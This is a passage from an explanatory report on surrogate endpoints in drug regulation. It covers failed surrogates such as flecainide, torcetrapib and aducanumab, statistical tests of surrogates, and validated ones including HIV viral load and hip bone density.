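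These results are some evidence that amyloid affects the symptoms, and they make the FDA's prediction more plausible than it was in 2021, but they don't show that aducanumab worked. The amount of amyloid a drug clears also doesn't reliably predict how much it slows decline. Another antibody, gantenerumab, cleared about as much amyloid as lecanemab in two trials that ran for more than two years, but the differences in decline between drug and placebo were 0.31 and 0.19 points, and neither was statistically significant. Researchers still dispute whether patients or their families would notice a difference of half a point on this scale. All these drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. In the lecanemab trial, 12.6% of patients on the drug had swelling, against 1.7% on placebo.

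### Four reasons for failure

Fleming and DeMets wrote before four of these five cases had happened, but their explanations fit the later ones well. They begin from a short rule: "A correlate does not a surrogate make." As with the lung cancer model, a measurement can track a disease closely without revealing what a treatment does. They describe four ways in which this can happen:

- *The surrogate marks the disease but doesn't cause the outcome.* Changing it then makes no difference to patients.
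- *The disease harms patients by several routes.* The drug acts on the route that runs through the surrogate and leaves the others alone.
- *The drug helps by a route that bypasses the surrogate.* Investigators then see no change in the surrogate and may discard a good drug.
- *The drug has other effects that have nothing to do with the disease.* These can cancel the benefit or outweigh it.

Fleming and DeMets think unrelated effects of the drug are usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate misleads. They add that a surrogate on the right causal pathway can still mislead if the drug changes it too little or too briefly. The five cases fit their scheme roughly as follows.

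| Drug | Most likely reason | Possible further reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide, flecainide | Unrelated effect: slowed electrical signals in the heart | Extra beats may mark a damaged heart and not cause the deaths |
| Torcetrapib | Unrelated effects, perhaps through aldosterone | HDL may mark low risk and not create it |
| Bevacizumab | Delay in growth too small, or other routes by which the cancer kills | Unrelated effects: bleeding, heart damage |
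| PI3K inhibitors | Unrelated effects: infections and immune damage | Delay in growth may matter less if later treatments work |
| Aducanumab | Other routes: amyloid is only part of the disease | Unrelated effects: brain swelling and bleeding |

The evidence for these assignments is uneven. The mechanism of flecainide's harm is well understood. The drug slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, and in muscle short of oxygen the slowed signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*). Most CAST patients had had a heart attack within the previous month, and many probably still had poor blood flow. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have since applied the result too broadly, to patients with stable heart disease unlike anyone in the trial, though they admit that the evidence for using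 flecainide in those patients is mostly observational.

Torcetrapib's effects unrelated to HDL probably account for the extra deaths, but they can't explain why evacetrapib, which lacked the effect on aldosterone, had no benefit. The simplest explanation is that raising HDL the way these drugs do doesn't protect people. Any of the five assignments could be wrong, and Fleming and DeMets call their own assignments speculation, because even in retrospect nobody fully understands how the diseases and drugs work.

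A drug can also help patients without changing the surrogate. None of the five drugs is an example, probably because such drugs rarely get far enough in testing for anyone to notice the benefit. Fleming and DeMets describe one that did. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells can't kill the germs they swallow. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore the killing and first planned a trial just long enough to measure that. Before the trial began, they changed the plan so that they could also count infections. Interferon cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the killing, so under the original plan they would have abandoned an effective treatment.

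Surrogates that fail for different reasons need different remedies. If a surrogate only marks the disease, trials of several drugs that change it can reveal this, and reviewers can then stop using it. But a drug's effects unrelated to the surrogate are specific to that drug, so a surrogate that worked for one drug can fail for the next. Fleming and DeMets thought that blood pressure, a reliable guide for low-dose diuretics, could mislead for a new class of drug. A more accurate model doesn't solve this problem. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that an AI prediction can stand in for the outcome only if the treatment's mechanism shows up in what the model measures.

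### What a reviewer could have seen

*Encainide and flecainide.* The clearest warning sign was that the FDA was approving drugs for long-term use in people whose arrhythmias weren't life-threatening, based on trials as short as two weeks. Reviewers also knew that the drugs could provoke arrhythmias. In early 1987, weeks after encainide's approval, an FDA medical officer asked that the company's promotional material mention this risk. A 1988 review of 14 trials of similar drugs found that the odds of early death were about a third higher with treatment, although the result was compatible with no effect. A review the following year found a significant increase in deaths.

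Some of the evidence went unpublished for years. In 1980 the cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues began a small trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class, and 9 of 48 patients on it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. They attributed the difference to chance. Hampton recounts in an article for the James Lind Library that several journals rejected the paper, which appeared only in 1993. The size of the harm also surprised nearly everyone. J. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the CAST steering committee, told the Los Angeles Times (*2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*) that he was "truly stunned and shocked".

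*Torcetrapib.* Pfizer had disclosed before the trial ended that the drug raised blood pressure, according to a news story reposted in biotech101's *Pfizer ends cholesterol-drug development* (2006). This was a warning that the drug did more than change cholesterol, and high blood pressure is a known cause of heart attacks and strokes. A reviewer weighing only the blood pressure against the better cholesterol might still have expected a net benefit. The effect on aldosterone became clear in the large trial, and strong evidence against HDL as a cause of lower heart-attack risk came later still. In 2012, for instance, geneticists reported that people who inherit a variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks.

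Almost all the important evidence on bevacizumab was available in 2008. In E2100, tumours took twice as long to grow in patients given the drug, but those patients lived only slightly longer. Doctors and patients knew who was taking it, which can influence when a doctor orders a scan or declares that a tumour has grown. An earlier trial of 462 patients with more heavily treated breast cancer had found that bevacizumab shrank more tumours without delaying progression or extending life. Only later trials could show that the drug would delay progression by one to three months, rather than the nearly six seen in E2100.

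*PI3K inhibitors.* Idelalisib went on sale in 2014 with the FDA's most prominent safety warning, which covered fatal liver damage, severe diarrhoea and lung inflammation. Reviewers therefore knew that the drug could kill, but for lymphoma they had no control group, so they couldn't tell whether it killed more people than it saved. They couldn't easily have foreseen that a drug that improved survival in frail, relapsed patients would reduce it in healthier ones. The reversal makes sense in hindsight, because patients whose cancer will soon kill them have much to gain from a toxic drug, while patients who could expect to live for years without it have more to lose.

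*Aducanumab.* This case required the least foresight because clinical results already existed. Similar reductions in amyloid had accompanied opposite results on clinical decline, and earlier large trials had failed to show that clearing amyloid reliably slowed it. The success of lecanemab and donanemab, which favours the surrogate, came later. In June 2021 it was reasonable to think that some antibody might one day slow the disease by clearing amyloid, but the data gave no good reason to think that aducanumab did.

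## Testing whether a surrogate predicts treatment effects

If earlier randomised trials measured both a surrogate and the clinical endpoint, reviewers can test the surrogate before relying on it. The first formal tests looked for evidence within a single trial. Statisticians later began comparing treatment effects across many trials, which comes closer to showing whether the next drug that improves the surrogate will also help patients.

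### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint, according to Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*. Under his definition, a surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the clinical endpoint. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

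- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the clinical endpoint.
- Patients' surrogate values predict their clinical outcomes.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment and those who didn't have the same outcomes.

The last criterion means that the treatment's whole effect on patients passes through the surrogate. Statisticians call this full mediation. Here is an invented example with a blood marker that can be low (good) or high (bad).

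| | Placebo | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a low marker | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Deaths among patients with a low marker | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Deaths among patients with a high marker | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Deaths overall | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Drug C meets all four criteria. It prevents six deaths per 100 patients, entirely by moving people from the high-marker group to the low-marker group. Drug D lowers the marker just as often, but it also has a separate effect that kills eight more patients per 100, whatever their marker value, so more people die on Drug D than on placebo.

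Full mediation is rarely provable, even for a drug like C, because failing to find a leftover effect doesn't show that there is none. If 1,000 people took Drug C and 1,000 took placebo, the estimate of the leftover effect would have a 95% margin of about three points in either direction, which is half the drug's benefit. The estimate also relies on comparing patients with the same marker value, and random assignment makes the whole groups comparable but not these subsets. Patients with a low marker on placebo reached it without the drug, perhaps because they were healthier to begin with, while those with a low marker on Drug C include people who needed the drug to reach it.

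Most surrogates capture only part of a treatment's effect, as Li and Wei (2026) note in *SurroPilot*. Even so, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes full capture as what regulators need to see. If a company claims to have shown full capture, its trial was probably too small to detect the rest of the effect.

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, the share that disappears after adjusting for the surrogate. For Drug C this is 100%. Drug D raises deaths by two points overall and by eight points after adjustment, so the formula gives minus 300%, which can't be a proportion. Ge and colleagues describe the measure as highly unstable and dependent on strict assumptions that often fail.

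### Patients and trials

Researchers who say that a surrogate "correlates with survival" may mean a patient-level association, in which patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, or a trial-level association, in which treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the clinical endpoint. The patient-level association is equally strong in every column of the invented example, because the death rate is always 20 points lower among people with a low marker. It therefore can't distinguish the drug that saves lives from the drug that increases deaths.

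Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022), in *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, found 15 published analyses of cancer surrogates by FDA researchers, several of which reported only patient-level results. One covered eight trials in myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease. Patients whose disease responded completely to treatment had a hazard ratio for death of 0.40 compared with patients who didn't respond. The response may have prolonged their lives, or healthier patients may have been more likely both to respond and to live longer. Patients also have to live long enough for doctors to record a response, which makes responders look better still. Walia and colleagues point out that a regulator needs to know whether patients will benefit if it approves a drug on this endpoint, which comparing responders with non-responders doesn't show.

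### Estimating the trial-level association

Ge and colleagues credit the method for estimating both associations from several trials to Buyse and colleagues, who introduced it in 2000. In its simplest form, the trial-level part has four steps:

1. Collect the randomised trials that measured both endpoints.
2. For each trial, calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the clinical endpoint. For events such as deaths, use the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is zero when the treatment has no effect and negative when it helps.
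3. Plot each trial as one point, with the effect on the surrogate along the horizontal axis and the effect on the clinical endpoint up the vertical axis.
4. Fit a straight line through the points, giving larger trials more weight: log hazard ratio = *a* + *b* × effect on the surrogate.

The slope *b* is the change in the clinical effect for each extra unit of surrogate effect. The intercept *a* should be close to zero, since a drug that doesn't change the surrogate shouldn't change outcomes if the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect on them. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in clinical effects that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. Some researchers report its square root, the correlation *r*, which makes the same result look stronger because an *r* of 0.7 is an R-squared of only 0.49.

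Each trial contributes one point, so 20 trials with 50,000 patients give 20 points. Random assignment within each trial makes its point a fair estimate of a treatment effect, but the line fitted through the points can still be confounded, because drugs weren't randomly assigned to trials and trials of stronger drugs may have enrolled different patients.

How well a surrogate predicts treatment effects can depend heavily on the outcome it is tested against. In the FDA's analyses of 14 trials in advanced lung cancer, effects on tumour shrinkage predicted effects on progression-free survival very well (*r* = 0.94) but effects on overall survival poorly (*r* = 0.30). Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate, so the first correlation alone does not validate tumour shrinkage as an endpoint.

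Only one of the 15 analyses, which covered event-free survival in eight acute myeloid leukaemia trials, found a strong correlation with overall survival (*r* = 0.93). Six analyses compared effects on progression-free and overall survival across trials, and their correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.83, with five at 0.51 or lower. Some of this weakness may come from later treatments obscuring effects on survival, as in the bevacizumab trials. However, 13 of the 15 analyses used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA, which Walia and colleagues say often include the most favourable results.

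In myeloma, a blood cancer, the surrogate looks better, but there are too few trials to be sure. Patients have no "minimal residual disease" if a test that can detect one cancer cell among 100,000 finds none after treatment. Ge and colleagues reconstructed patient data from the published survival curves of eleven trials. Patients without residual disease had a hazard ratio of about 0.29 for progression or death, compared with patients who still had it. The trial-level R-squared was 0.68, but its confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 0.89, so the surrogate might explain anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 90% of the variation in treatment effects between trials. The drugs in these trials had similar effects, which made the relationship hard to estimate. The surrogate was again tested against progression-free survival.

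### Setting a pass mark

The FDA has not published a threshold for any of these statistics. In April 2024, its advisers considered residual disease as a surrogate in myeloma, and the international team that submitted one of the analyses had set its own thresholds. The team required a fully validated surrogate to have a trial-level R-squared above 0.8 on at least one of two estimates, neither estimate below 0.7, a lower confidence limit above 0.6, and a strong patient-level association. A strong patient-level association alone was enough for a surrogate to count as reasonably likely to predict benefit. The FDA now accepts residual disease as an endpoint for accelerated approval in myeloma.

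Ge and colleagues tested these criteria on simulated trials with a known true association. When the true trial-level R-squared was only 0.30, the criteria rated the surrogate as reasonably likely in nearly 99% of simulations, even with no patient-level association. This is possibly because patients who live longer have more time to become responders, which inflates the patient-level estimate. The criteria for full validation were harder to meet but accepted about a quarter of surrogates whose true R-squared was 0.65. They also rejected more than a quarter of surrogates that should have passed, with a true R-squared of 0.95 and a real patient-level association. Reviewers should therefore give a patient-level association very little weight on its own, and should look at the lower end of the trial-level interval before the point estimate.

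Researchers are extending the method to thousands of measurements at once. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes a way to score each candidate in each trial, combine the scores across trials, and accept only candidates whose result falls within an equivalence margin. The test case was gene activity as a surrogate for the antibody response to flu vaccine. Requiring proof of equivalence is the right standard because a small, noisy dataset can't pass by default. Reviewers could use the same graph to test an index that AI computes from many measurements, with effects on the index along the horizontal axis.

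### The surrogate threshold effect

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts, at a stated confidence level, some benefit on the clinical endpoint. Burzykowski and Buyse proposed it in 2006, as Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) explain in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Reviewers can use it to judge how much a new drug has to improve the surrogate, whereas R-squared only summarises past trials.

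Suppose, as an invented example, that past trials give a line through zero on which each unit of improvement in the surrogate lowers the predicted log hazard ratio by 0.10, with a 95% prediction margin of 0.20 in either direction. A drug that improves the surrogate by *x* units then has a predicted log hazard ratio between −0.10*x* − 0.20 and −0.10*x* + 0.20. The upper end is below zero, which means benefit, only if *x* is more than 2, so the surrogate threshold effect is 2 units.

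| Improvement in surrogate | Predicted hazard ratio | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.86 | 0.70 to 1.05 |
| 2 units | 0.82 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 2.5 units | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 3 units | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.90 |

A drug that improves the surrogate by 2.5 units passes, but one that improves it by 1.5 units doesn't. The weaker drug may still work, since the best guess is that it cuts the event rate by 14%, but the company would have to measure the clinical endpoint to show that it does. Researchers have also calculated thresholds for real surrogates, including bone density as a predictor of fractures.

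Overlooking any of three details can make a drug appear to pass when it shouldn't. First, the margin has to cover where a single new trial might fall, not just the uncertainty about the line. Uncertainty about the line shrinks as trials accumulate, so using it alone sets the threshold too low. Second, the new drug's effect on the surrogate is also an estimate. If the trial measured 2.5 units with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.3, the true effect could be below the threshold, and a cautious reviewer would want the whole interval above it. Third, an effect above the threshold predicts only *some* benefit. For a toxic drug, a reviewer might want confidence that it cuts the event rate by at least 10%, which in this example would take slightly more than 3 units.

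### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. Examples include the invented Drug D and the real drugs encainide and flecainide.

In 2002 Wang and Taylor identified three conditions that together rule out the paradox. The treatment must shift surrogate values in the right direction across their whole range, better values must go with better outcomes, and at any given value treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. Drug D breaks the last condition, but a drug can do so and still help. If Drug D's other effects killed two extra patients in every 100 instead of eight, overall deaths would be 18%, still below the 22% on placebo. Hsiao and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that researchers can check the conditions only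 in trials that measured the clinical endpoint. In a new trial that relies on the surrogate, they have to assume that the old relationship still holds.

Recent methods are designed to measure how badly that assumption would have to fail before the drug did harm. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, start with past studies that measured both endpoints. They fit a curve linking the surrogate to the outcome in each treatment group and estimate how much the curve varies between studies. They then generate hundreds of plausible curves for the new study, apply each to the surrogate values measured there, and calculate the share of cases in which the treatment comes out harmful. They call this share the "resilience probability", although a high value means the surrogate is dangerous to rely on.

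Hsiao and Parast tried the method on data comparing two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. A short symptom scale served as the surrogate for a longer one. They held back two psychiatrists' results. For the first psychiatrist, the new drug had looked better on the short scale and worse on the long one, and the method estimated a 0.15 probability of harm. For the second, the drug had looked better on both scales, and the estimate was 0.02. The method correctly ranked the first case as riskier, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, too large to distinguish the two cases reliably. If a psychiatrist had only a handful of patients in each group, the two scales could also disagree by chance.

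When only one earlier study exists, researchers must choose how different the new study might be. Hsiao and colleagues did this for two HIV trials, using immune cell counts as the surrogate for the amount of virus in the blood. Under their main assumptions, the probability of harm was 1.4%, but the result was no longer reassuring when they assumed much larger differences between the trials. A reviewer who receives such a figure should ask how large a difference the researchers allowed for.

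Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so trial data never fully reveal whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of possibilities that fit the data and score the surrogate on the worst of them. The score falls to zero if the data can't rule out that the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues say that a low score doesn't prove a surrogate invalid, and that a good one doesn't by itself exclude the ordinary paradox. None of these methods is ready to serve as a pass mark, but a reviewer can use them to spot fragile conclusions.

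### What a high R-squared leaves out

Even a strong trial-level association describes only the treatments and patients in the trials behind it. According to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, a claim about a surrogate has to specify the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population. Torcetrapib shows why the class matters. It lowered LDL cholesterol, as statins do, so a line fitted to trials of statins, which prevent heart attacks, would have wrongly predicted a benefit. The prediction margin assumes that a new drug follows the same relationship as the earlier ones, which a drug with a new mechanism may not. If the past trials cover several classes of drug, a reviewer can ask the company to leave out one class at a time, refit the line and check whether it predicts the effects of the missing class. This check isn't possible if the trials cover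 only one class.

The population matters for the same reason. Li and Wei warn that a surrogate can work in one group of patients and fail in another. Idelalisib's contrasting survival results in frail and healthier patients suggest how much this can matter.

R-squared is unreliable when there are few trials. One unusual trial can determine the slope, and the result can depend more on the choice of formula than on the data. R-squared for the eleven myeloma trials was 0.68, but when Ge and colleagues adjusted it for estimation error, it rose to 0.998, with an interval from 0.33 to 1. If a company reported only the 0.998, its surrogate would look nearly perfect.

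Harms unrelated to the surrogate are the hardest problem to solve. If the clinical endpoint is fractures or strokes, the line contains no information about liver damage or infections. If the endpoint is death from any cause, the line reflects only the side effects of past drugs. As with the PI3K inhibitors, only data on the new drug can reveal such harms.

### How rarely researchers run the test

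For most surrogates that the FDA accepts outside cancer, no one has published a trial-level analysis, which is a meta-analysis of clinical trials that compares effects on the surrogate with effects on a clinical outcome. Joshua Wallach of Emory University and his colleagues searched for such analyses in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a review in JAMA. They found none for 22 of the 37 surrogates they took from the FDA's table, which covered 32 chronic diseases.

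The other 15 surrogates had 54 meta-analyses between them, typically covering 18 or 19 trials and about 90,000 patients. These meta-analyses reported a correlation or an R-squared for only 59 of the 109 pairings of a surrogate with a clinical outcome. Of those 59, only 10 had at least one result that met the reviewers' standard for high strength, an *r* of at least 0.85 or an R-squared of at least 0.72. Three surrogates had consistent, high-quality evidence of a strong association, according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024).

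Joseph Ross of Yale, the senior author, told Craven (2024, *Study*) that some surrogates are strong. He gave two examples: the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, for chronic lung disease, and protein in the urine, for a group of kidney diseases. The evidence for urine protein came from a single meta-analysis.

A surrogate may be good even without a meta-analysis, because the FDA may hold unpublished evidence or because the surrogate hardly needs a statistical test. *Using surrogate markers for disease* (2024), a physician's summary of the review, includes among the 22 carbon monoxide in smokers' breath, which shows fairly directly whether someone has been smoking. But the list also includes lung function in asthma, which is less obviously linked to how patients fare.

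The gap matters most for the 17 of the 22 that the FDA considers suitable for traditional approval. Craven reports that, by the FDA's own account, this use requires at least evidence from meta-analyses. Traditional approval doesn't depend on a later confirmatory trial, so if one of these surrogates is misleading, there may be no study to reveal it. Approvals based on surrogates rose from about 43% of new products in 1995–1997 to roughly 60% in 2015–2017, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*.

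Ross wants the FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or state that no studies exist. He also suggests that the agency reconsider traditional approval for drugs whose surrogates have shown only weak associations in several meta-analyses.

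## Surrogate endpoints that held up, and the conditions they met

A few surrogates have much stronger evidence than the 22 with no published trial-level analysis. Regulators have long approved HIV drugs based on viral load, cholesterol drugs based on LDL and blood pressure drugs based on blood pressure, and later trials have mostly supported those approvals. Since December 2025, companies have also been able to use bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis drugs. All of these surrogates except viral load have been misleading for at least one treatment, and those cases show how far a good surrogate can be trusted.

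### HIV: viral load and the CD4 count

HIV destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. When too few remain, patients develop AIDS and die of infections that a healthy body would control. The CD4 count falls years before that and predicts well who will fall ill, so it was the obvious surrogate for early HIV drugs, but it disappointed. The 1993 review *Surrogate endpoints* cites a large placebo-controlled trial in people without symptoms, in which zidovudine, the first HIV drug, affected CD4 counts but not how many people progressed or died.

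*CD4 cell count as a surrogate endpoint in HIV clinical trials* (1998) covers 24 treatment comparisons from 15 trials. The change in CD4 count over six months explained only 16% of the treatments' effect on AIDS or death (confidence interval 7% to 26%). The count still had some use for screening drugs, because a treatment that raised it by at least 30 to 40 cells per microlitre more than another very probably also did better at preventing AIDS or death.

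A drug can raise CD4 counts without acting on the virus, as interleukin-2 does, and this is a larger problem than how much the counts vary from one measurement to the next. In a trial of about 4,100 patients, most of them already on HIV drugs, those who also got interleukin-2 averaged 160 more CD4 cells per microlitre than the others over about seven years. Their rate of serious infection or death was nearly the same (hazard ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.75 to 1.16).

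Viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood, is closer to the cause of the disease than the CD4 count is. In 16 randomised trials of zidovudine's drug class, each tenfold fall in a patient's viral load by week 24 was associated with a 51% lower rate of AIDS or death. The trial-level evidence was weaker than this patient-level association. Treatments that lowered viral load more tended to prevent more AIDS and deaths, but when statisticians analysed both markers together, only the CD4 count remained significant. These early trials therefore don't show that viral load was the better surrogate.

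The evidence for viral load as a surrogate endpoint in HIV became strong once drugs could keep the virus suppressed. A single drug lowered the virus for some months until resistant strains took over. From the mid-1990s, doctors combined several drugs and could keep the virus below the level that tests detect, and AIDS deaths in rich countries fell steeply. A later trial, SMART, randomly assigned 5,472 patients either to stay on treatment or to stop it whenever their CD4 count was high. Those assigned to stop had 2.6 times the rate of serious infection or death.

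The FDA changed its rules as this evidence came in. It had used CD4 counts and viral load only for accelerated approval and wanted clinical endpoints for traditional approval, as *New guidance assists HIV drug development* explains. In 2002 it set out how companies could win traditional approval based on viral load, and it renewed that advice in 2015, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes HIV drug development guidance*. Companies now usually report the share of patients whose virus is undetectable after 48 weeks, a more demanding endpoint than a fall in viral load at week 24. A 2010 presentation posted by the Forum for Collaborative Research called viral load the most rigorously confirmed surrogate in drug development.

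Even so, Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues (2001) point out in *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials* that viral load doesn't always capture toxic effects or multidrug resistance, which uses up a patient's future treatment options.

### Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

Blood pressure has the most trial evidence. In 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants, each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about 20% and strokes by about 27%. *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density* (Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2022) gives a surrogate threshold effect of 7.4 mm Hg for strokes.

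Several classes of drug lower blood pressure in different ways, and most prevent about as many cardiovascular events as the reduction in pressure predicts. Blood pressure predicts strokes well for nearly every class but heart failure less reliably. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients on doxazosin had blood pressure only 2 or 3 mm Hg higher than patients on a diuretic but twice the rate of heart failure, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 2000.

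The slope for LDL cholesterol comes mainly from statins. In 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants, each reduction of 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) cut major vascular events by about 22%. The table applies that slope to five other treatments. The predictions are rough, because the trials counted somewhat different events.

| Treatment | Extra fall in LDL (mmol/L) | Predicted change in events | Observed change |
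|---|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe | 0.4 | −10% | −6% |
| Evolocumab | 1.5 | −31% | −15% |
| Niacin with laropiprant | 0.25 | −6% | −4%, could be chance |
| Evacetrapib | 0.75 | −17% | +1%, could be chance |
| Oestrogen with progestin | 0.4 | −10% | +24% |

Ezetimibe is a modest success for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate. It blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut, whereas statins reduce cholesterol production in the liver, and it still prevented cardiovascular events. But regulators approved it in 2002 because it lowered LDL, twelve years before that result. It also didn't reduce cardiovascular deaths, which fits the threshold that Eastell and colleagues cite. For statins, LDL must fall by 1.4 mmol/L to predict fewer cardiovascular deaths, more than three times the reduction ezetimibe achieved.

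Evolocumab prevented about half as many events as predicted, probably because its trial lasted only about two years, while the slope used for the prediction is an average over roughly five. Statins also have a smaller effect in the first year. Niacin's result was close to the prediction, and its effect was too small to matter, especially as the drug also caused serious side effects.

The last two rows are real failures, because a reviewer who knew only the LDL results would have expected both treatments to work. Evacetrapib, the CETP blocker that raised HDL without helping patients, also lowered LDL substantially. One explanation is that blocking CETP reduces the cholesterol in LDL particles more than it reduces the number of particles, and the number seems to matter more for the arteries. Hormone treatment with oestrogen and progestin promotes blood clots, which is probably how it did harm.

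### Bone density

Osteoporosis makes bones fragile, and its treatments aim to prevent fractures. Fractures are rare enough that a trial counting them typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, takes three to five years or more and costs more than $500 million, according to the Institute for Progress. Bone mineral density, which doctors measure with a low-dose X-ray scan called DXA, changes in nearly every patient within two years.

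Fluoride had cast doubt on bone density as a surrogate for fractures. In a trial of 202 women published in 1990, it raised bone density in the spine by 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere became about three times as common. Fluoride replaces part of the bone mineral, which makes the tissue denser but more brittle. After the trial, regulators insisted on fracture results.

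The Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) began in 2013 to test whether bone density works as a surrogate endpoint for other drugs. Its researchers assembled individual patients' data from 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants, according to the FNIH, the foundation that managed the project. No single analysis used all 52 trials, because they had not all measured density at the same skeletal site and time.

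The main analysis in *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (Black, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 placebo-controlled trials with 91,779 participants. For each trial, the researchers compared the drug's effect on bone density after 24 months with its effect on fractures. For hip density, the trial-level R-squared was 0.73 for spinal fractures, 0.53 for other fractures and 0.41 for hip fractures. Changes in hip density explained between 44% and 67% of the drugs' effect on fractures. The R-squared values are respectable, but none would have met the 0.8 threshold that the myeloma researchers set.

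Eastell and colleagues then used 16 of the trials to calculate thresholds for the percentage gain in hip density, compared with placebo, that predicts a given reduction in fractures.

| Reduction in fractures | Any fracture | Spine | Hip | Outside the spine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| More than 10% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| More than 30% | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.8 | no estimate |

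The drugs in these trials raised hip density by 1.3% to 5.4%, so the 5.8% in the bottom row is an extrapolation. A company could win approval on a gain of 2%, which predicts fewer spinal fractures but does not support a claim about hip fractures, the most dangerous kind.

Eastell and colleagues also checked how often a drug that passed a threshold had reduced fractures significantly. It had in 27 of 28 cases from the original trials and in 10 of 11 from trials they hadn't used to set the thresholds. The check is weaker than it looks because they left out trials with too few fractures to detect the drug's effect, and they judged this by the effect each trial had observed. A trial of a useless drug would need an almost unlimited number of fractures to be included, so it would be left out instead of counted as a failure. The one failure among the 11 was fluoride, which stayed in because it increased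 fractures a lot.

A better test is whether the relationship holds for drugs that work differently. Most osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone, while a few newer ones build it. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, compared an analysis of all placebo-controlled trials with one restricted to drugs that slow breakdown. The threshold for fractures that cause symptoms was 2.04% in the first and 2.07% in the second. Romosozumab, which both builds bone and slows its loss, raised hip density by about 6% in a year, and its effect on fractures was within the predicted range. Three drugs related to parathyroid hormone prevented more spinal fractures than predicted. But only five trials tested drugs outside the main group, and only two of those measured density at 24 months. The confidence interval for the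 spinal R-squared was also wide, from 0.33 to 0.84.

Trials can be much smaller when they measure bone mineral density instead of fractures. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, drew thousands of small simulated trials from the data of large ones. With about 500 patients, at least 90% of the simulated trials agreed with the real fracture result in 9 of 11 spinal fracture studies. When they required the whole confidence interval for density to clear the threshold, as a cautious reviewer would, the count fell to 7 of 11.

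### What the FDA qualified, and why it took twelve years

On 19 December 2025 the FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured by DXA, as a surrogate endpoint for fractures. Companies may use it in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually support approval, in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The FDA (2025) gave no threshold in its announcement.

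Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, adds that the evidence concerns average differences between trial groups, so it doesn't show that a patient whose density rises is protected. He also thinks a drug with a truly new mechanism may need more evidence, and fluoride is the obvious reason. Eastell and colleagues want companies to show in animals that bone strength rises with bone mass, a requirement that would probably have stopped fluoride before it reached patients. They also left out trials of strontium, which makes bone look denser on a scan than it is.

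The project needed no new measurements, since density was already routine in osteoporosis trials. It took twelve years anyway, for reasons that the Institute for Progress traced in interviews with its leaders:

- *Scattered data.* About 15 companies had run the trials. Some datasets had changed owners through mergers or licensing, and the team had to negotiate legal terms for each transfer. Gathering the data took until 2018.
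- *Little money.* The project raised about $2 million in all, including a grant from the National Dairy Council. Any company could use a qualified endpoint, so no company had much reason to pay for it.
- *Part-time staff.* A small group of academics ran the project alongside their teaching, research and clinics.
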